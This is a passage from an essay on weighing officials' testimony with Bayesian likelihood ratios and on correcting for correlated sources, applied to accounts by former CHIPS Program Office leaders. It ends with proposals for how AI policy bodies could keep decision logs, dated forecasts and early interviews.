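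The chair's account barely moves the estimate because the researcher has learned only that the chair said it. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise political scientists to record testimony in the form "source S stated X". They imagine a president's adviser who says that Congress agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The adviser would have little reason to hide this if it were true, but would also have a strong reason to say it if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress. A researcher who records the story as a fact about Congress has already ruled out bribery.

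A memoir that never mentioned access would have been much stronger evidence. On the same numbers, 5% of chairs leave access out when it was decisive and 30% when it was not, so the omission should lower the estimate from 30% to about 7%. An omission is evidence against a claim only if the author would have been glad to make it. Eden's silence about Sèvres was no evidence against a secret agreement, because he would have kept quiet whether or not there was one.

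In the table, the chance that the chair praises access when it was decisive stays at 0.95. The other inputs vary.

| Chance of the same praise if access was not decisive | Estimate after reading, from 10% | From 30% | From 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10% | 31% | 51% |
| 0.70 | 13% | 37% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 17% | 45% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 26% | 58% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 51% | 80% | 90% |

The account would raise a researcher's confidence from 30% to above 50% only if the chance of undeserved praise were below about 41%. Researchers could estimate this chance by counting how often the heads of comparable agencies praise their own access, including at agencies where other evidence suggests that access made little difference.

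### A chair who admits a mistake

Now suppose the same chair admits that the agency ordered essential equipment months too late. The researcher had also put the chance of this delay at 30%. A chair who made the mistake might admit it with probability 0.60, and one who did not might confess to it with probability 0.05, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. Of 1,000 chairs, 180 would confess truly and 35 falsely, so the estimate rises to about 84%.

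That result depends heavily on the 0.05. If chairs sometimes volunteer a fault to seem candid, the right number might be 0.20, and the estimate would rise only to 56%. At 0.01 it would reach 96%. The usual doubts about statements against interest, such as whether the confession hurts the author at all, are all doubts about this probability, so estimating it deserves most of the researcher's effort.

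The chair's admission makes the late order likely, but it leaves the claim about access at 37%. A reader might reasonably decide that such a frank author is less prone to undeserved praise and lower the probability of such praise from 0.70 to 0.50, which would raise the access claim to 45%. Going further would mean trusting the author about everything, a habit that Langlois and Seignobos warned against.

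### One witness counted three times

The chair has also given a lecture about direct access and submitted a written statement to an inquiry, and most of the statement comes from the book. Bingham's accounts of the Vaccine Taskforce overlap in a similar way. A researcher who counts the book, lecture and statement as three independent sources will multiply the odds by 1.36 three times and arrive at 52%, so the claim will look more likely than not even though all three accounts come from one person. Counting ten podcast interviews the same way would raise the estimate from 30% to 90%.

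A researcher should judge how likely the statement was, given that the book already existed. If the chair copied the passage, it would have appeared in the statement whether or not it was true, so the statement's likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 37%. Fairfield and Charman handled two real interviews in a similar way. A Chilean finance official and a former president both told Fairfield that the president's public challenge over inequality had forced the opposition to accept a tax reform in 2005. The two had almost certainly discussed it with each other, so she and Charman treated their interviews as a single piece of evidence.

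Most cases fall between a copy and an independent witness. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) restates a formula from the decision researchers Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler for measurements with correlated errors. If *k* sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent sources. Three former colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half independent witnesses. Thirty are worth 1.94, and no number of them can be worth more than two. The errors of former staff who all know that their agency succeeded may well be this closely correlated.

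Shao and colleagues also calculate exact values for sources that can only say yes or no and are right 65% of the time. The table's middle column gives their values for three matching reports from one source, and the last column applies them to the chair as a rough guide.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Three reports are worth | Estimate for direct access, from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
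| 0 | 3 independent reports | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% |

The common rule "count each source once" is therefore right only when a source's reports are pure copies of one another. Shao and colleagues tested the rule by giving language models sets of reports and telling them to follow it. When one source's reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and ended up further from the correct answer than without it. A human reader can also discard too much. Bingham's answers at the Covid-19 Inquiry, for instance, described a dispute between departments that her written statement had denied. A second account by the same person deserves some weight when someone else chose the questions.

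### Are these numbers falsely precise?

Fairfield and Charman, who recommend this kind of reasoning, concede that quantification may simply disguise ambiguity "with false precision". A physicist can derive the probability of a reading from a theory of the instrument, but there is no comparable theory of what former chairs will say. Giving a range instead of a single figure does not solve the problem, because the ends of the range are just as arbitrary. The work is also slow. Fairfield and Charman's full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the article it came from, which also covered three other cases.

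Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, went further and argued that the method's supporters had offered no clear guidelines and ignored its pitfalls. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more positive view of what the method can add to qualitative research. The objection is strongest against publishing a figure such as "37%", which looks like a measurement, and weaker against using the numbers to find out which judgments matter.

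The exact probabilities matter little for the chair's praise. Any probability of undeserved praise from 0.50 to 0.90 leaves the estimate between 31% and 45%, so a researcher can conclude that the praise is weak evidence without knowing the number. They matter more for the confession, where the estimate ranges from 56% to 96%, so a careful writer would say only that the mistake probably happened.

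Using numbers also lets two readers see where they disagree. If one ends at 37% and the other at 58%, they may agree about what the chair wrote and about their starting estimates but differ over how readily chairs praise their own access. They can check that against other memoirs, which is more productive than arguing about whether the chair is honest.

Fairfield and Charman suggest a cruder scale. They take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and multiply by ten, which gives decibels, as for sound. One decibel is roughly the smallest change in confidence that people can reliably judge, and they would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The chair's praise scores 1.3, barely above that minimum, and the confession scores about 11.

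How strongly an account supports an explanation depends on the rival explanation it is compared with. Members of Chile's governing coalition told Fairfield that the right had blocked the same tax change on every earlier occasion. She and Charman score this at 30 decibels against the theory that Chile's consensual institutions produced the reform, since those institutions had not changed. They score it at only 3 against the theory that wealthy Chileans had less at stake by 2005. So a researcher who asks whether a chair would praise access "if access was not decisive" also has to say what would have been decisive instead. A chair whose agency succeeded because it had unlimited money might still credit access, while one whose agency depended on a brilliant chief scientist might find it awkward to leave the scientist out.

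### Officials who publish early

Researchers no longer have to wait seventeen years for a book like Groves's. The editors of Statecraft, a weekly interview series supported by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, look for people who "can reasonably claim ownership of a particular policy". They ask how these people achieved their goal, whom they had to win over and what they learned from failing. The interviews are a very good source on procedure, such as which office has to approve a form and how long that takes, but a poor one on how often a method works, because most guests are there to explain something they got done. The guests also tend to have been in charge of the policy they discuss.

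In December 2025, Statecraft interviewed three former leaders of the CHIPS Program Office in *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to persuade companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States. Mike Schmidt directed the office, Todd Fisher ran its investments and Sara Myers ran its operations. The three are also writing about their experience in IFP's newsletter *Factory Settings*.

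Schmidt, a fellow at IFP, has also told the story on podcasts for Lawfare and American Compass (*How to Rebuild American Industry with Mike Schmidt*). He and Fisher told it again in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026). The two are close colleagues who worked on the same deals for two years and now write together. The interviews are worth reading for new questions and details, but their agreement adds little evidence that the account is right.

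### Checking the CHIPS story

A researcher can check an account like this by splitting the lesson into the four claims, dating each source, looking for people who disagreed or worked in more junior roles, finding records from the time, and writing down what would prove the lesson wrong. The officials credit much of their speed to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Towards the end, they met her every Monday to go through the deals one by one, and she would ask which chief executive she could call. Someone designing an AI unit might conclude that a weekly meeting with a minister speeds up a new agency.

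That lesson contains four claims: the meetings happened and the deals closed, the meetings helped close the deals, the country got more factories than it would have otherwise, and an AI unit would benefit in the same way. Only the first has much outside support. Schmidt says the office awarded $34 billion in under two and a half years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the department's documents and reported in *Semiconductors* (2025) that Commerce had awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding to 40 projects by July 2025. GAO's figure excludes a separate programme called Secure Enclave, which probably explains most of the gap. The auditors also confirmed that officials gave the most weight to economic and national security, as the three say they did.

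The officials spoke less than a year after most of them had left, when companies had reported reaching only 24 of 161 project milestones. Nobody knew whether the programme would work, so there was less room for hindsight bias than in most memoirs. But hindsight could still have affected their accounts, because a boom in demand from AI had by then made the factories look like a very good bet, and Fisher told ChinaTalk that the original plans had not allowed for it. The office's February 2023 statement of its goals, *Vision for Success*, is a better guide to what its leaders expected.

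Researchers also need to date the events within an account. Schmidt places the Monday meetings about individual deals in the last phase, when the office was turning preliminary terms into contracts. Intel's preliminary terms came in March 2024, and those for the other three largest recipients followed soon after. If the meetings started after these terms were set, they may have helped the office finish the contracts, but they cannot explain the terms. Raimondo's calendar would show when the meetings started.

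Dissenters are harder to find, because the published accounts come mostly from the top. A researcher could start with the companies whose applications failed, since only 40 projects had come out of 103 applications by July 2025. Officials at the Labor Department, which dealt with the office over wage rules, might also remember things differently. Goetzel, in a piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, collects first-person accounts by less senior officials, including Rachel Lipson, an adviser on the CHIPS team. Lipson describes visiting Phoenix in April 2023, a month after she joined, and seeing the largest cranes of her life. Her account is good evidence of why people worked so hard, but she is no critic, and junior staff who admired the project will not correct its leaders' accounts.

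A record from the time supports the insiders' account of hiring but also complicates it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) reports that the CHIPS offices had hired 149 people by September 2023 against a goal of 135. The inspectors also criticised the offices for having no full workforce plan, a criticism Myers dismissed in 2025 as "absolutely absurd". But NIST, the Commerce agency that housed the offices, had accepted the inspectors' recommendations in April 2024. Agencies often accept recommendations to end an argument, so this doesn't show that the leaders agreed with the criticism, but it does show that the scornful version came later.

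The officials say they wrote down the reasons for their choices and documented more than they needed to. A GAO audit in 2026 found that the department had not kept a documented profile of the programme's fraud risks, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*. Both can be true, since explaining choices and tracking fraud require different records, but a researcher should not assume the files are complete.

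Fisher made an admission much like the one about the late equipment order. The Davis–Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay local prevailing wages. The office had urged companies to start building before they received their awards, then found that the law might apply to work already done by as many as 20,000 people who had since left the site. "I had no idea what Davis-Bacon was," Fisher said, adding that the office would have set itself up differently. A former investment chief is unlikely to have invented such an embarrassing admission. Anyone setting up an agency to fund data centres can use it straight away by checking which existing laws apply to the funding.

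The last step is to write down what would refute the lesson before looking at the evidence. Suppose a researcher decides that the Monday meetings did not matter if awards kept coming at the same pace after Raimondo left in January 2025. The pace fell. About 38 of the first 40 projects had awards by then, and Commerce made only two more by July 2025 and nine in the year or so after that, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). But this result was likely whether or not the meetings mattered. Most of the money had already been awarded, and the end of the Biden administration had given companies and officials a stronger deadline than any minister's meetings could. A better test is whether deals moved faster in the weeks after Raimondo took them up than in the weeks before.

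### More factories than otherwise?

Testing the claim that CHIPS did better than the alternative requires evidence from people outside the office. Schmidt himself told ChinaTalk that a worldwide wave of factory building was inevitable once AI took off, and that CHIPS affected where the factories went. He also credits a 25% tax credit that his office did not run. In the Mercatus Center's *Does America Need an Industrial Policy for Semiconductors?*, the economic policy analyst Scott Lincicome points out that companies announced many of these investments before the programme started. GAO's audit supports his point in one important case, a Phoenix factory that was the only project complete by June 2025. Its construction started before the Act passed, and its owner received $2.9 billion.

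The officials reply that they deliberately paid for a small part of a company's first factory and used the money to bargain for a second and third. If so, the later factories are the fair test, and they are still years from completion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, customer demand appears to have shaped some of the schedules, and plans to limit environmental damage may also have delayed some factories. In the Statecraft interview, by contrast, the officials treat environmental law as a problem that Congress largely removed.

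Outsiders can also measure effects that nobody in the office could see. In 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published *Where the CHIPS Fall*, which compares Maricopa County, home to Phoenix, with a weighted mixture of other places that had similar earlier trends. After construction began in 2021, the affected industries in the county had on average roughly 11,500 to 16,400 more jobs than the comparison group. Most of those jobs were in construction and among suppliers, with no measurable net gain in chip manufacturing. This doesn't contradict Fisher, who had said that CHIPS was not a jobs programme. The study measures the factories' effect on Phoenix, which leaves open whether they would have come without the Act.

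The officials give mixed advice on whether the method would work elsewhere. Fisher remembers telling Schmidt, before the deals were done, that "nothing about it seems repeatable or sustainable". They started *Factory Settings* to make it repeatable, which gives them a reason to find transferable lessons. Schmidt nevertheless told ChinaTalk that simple tax credits should be the default, and that an office with wide discretion needs a stronger justification. His caution plays down the importance of the job that made his name, so it deserves more weight than his praise of the office.

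### What AI bodies could write down now

Bodies such as the AI Security Institute and the AI Taskforce are young enough to spare later researchers much of this work by keeping records as events happen. Suppose the AI Taskforce's records included a note from its third month in which the chair described how a call to the Prime Minister had rescued a decision. The chair would have had less reason than a memoirist to write this if access had not mattered, because nobody yet knew whether the taskforce would succeed. If the probability of such a note were 0.60 when access to the Prime Minister was decisive and 0.20 when it was not, the note would raise the estimated probability that access was decisive from 30% to 56%. The same praise in a memoir would raise it to only 37%.

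A decision log could be one page per major decision, written on the day. It should list the options the group rejected, who disagreed and why, and what would change the group's mind. If the Institute chose to test new models for one danger before another, the log would show whether it thought that danger was more likely or had hired the right people for it first. The log would also be the only record of options the group dropped because a minister would object.

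The main obstacle is fear of oversight. Schmidt says it leads officials to design processes to be immune from criticism, and Myers says that any departure from what they wrote down gives an inspector something to investigate. Officials who expect a journalist to read the log next month will fill it with safe reasons. A body could keep the formal record open to auditors and close the candid part for a fixed period, perhaps ten years. An archive could hold the copy so that nobody could edit it later.

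Dated forecasts take less effort. Commerce predicts that the United States will make 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, and anyone will be able to check that figure. Judging a unit's foresight takes many such forecasts, perhaps fifty. If a unit gives fifty events a 70% chance each, about 35 of them should happen. If only 20 do, its leaders were overconfident, even if they later remember their predictions as sound. AI bodies could forecast how soon a department will adopt a tool, or how a new model will score on a test before anyone runs it.

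Interviews should start early and include people who will never write a book. An outside historian could speak to the leaders, some junior staff and everyone who resigns, at six months and again when they leave. The historian should also interview the people who were responsible for the work before the new body took over, because new leaders tend to remember what they inherited as worse than it was. Each interview would start with the person's own story and turn to the documents afterwards, the order that worked for Reynolds's Finnish diplomats.

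People speak more frankly under an embargo, but courts can override it. Boston College recorded former Northern Irish paramilitaries who understood that the tapes would stay closed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British police, subpoenaed some of the tapes. Anyone recording officials at an AI body should get legal advice first and tell the officials which courts and inquiries could obtain the recordings.
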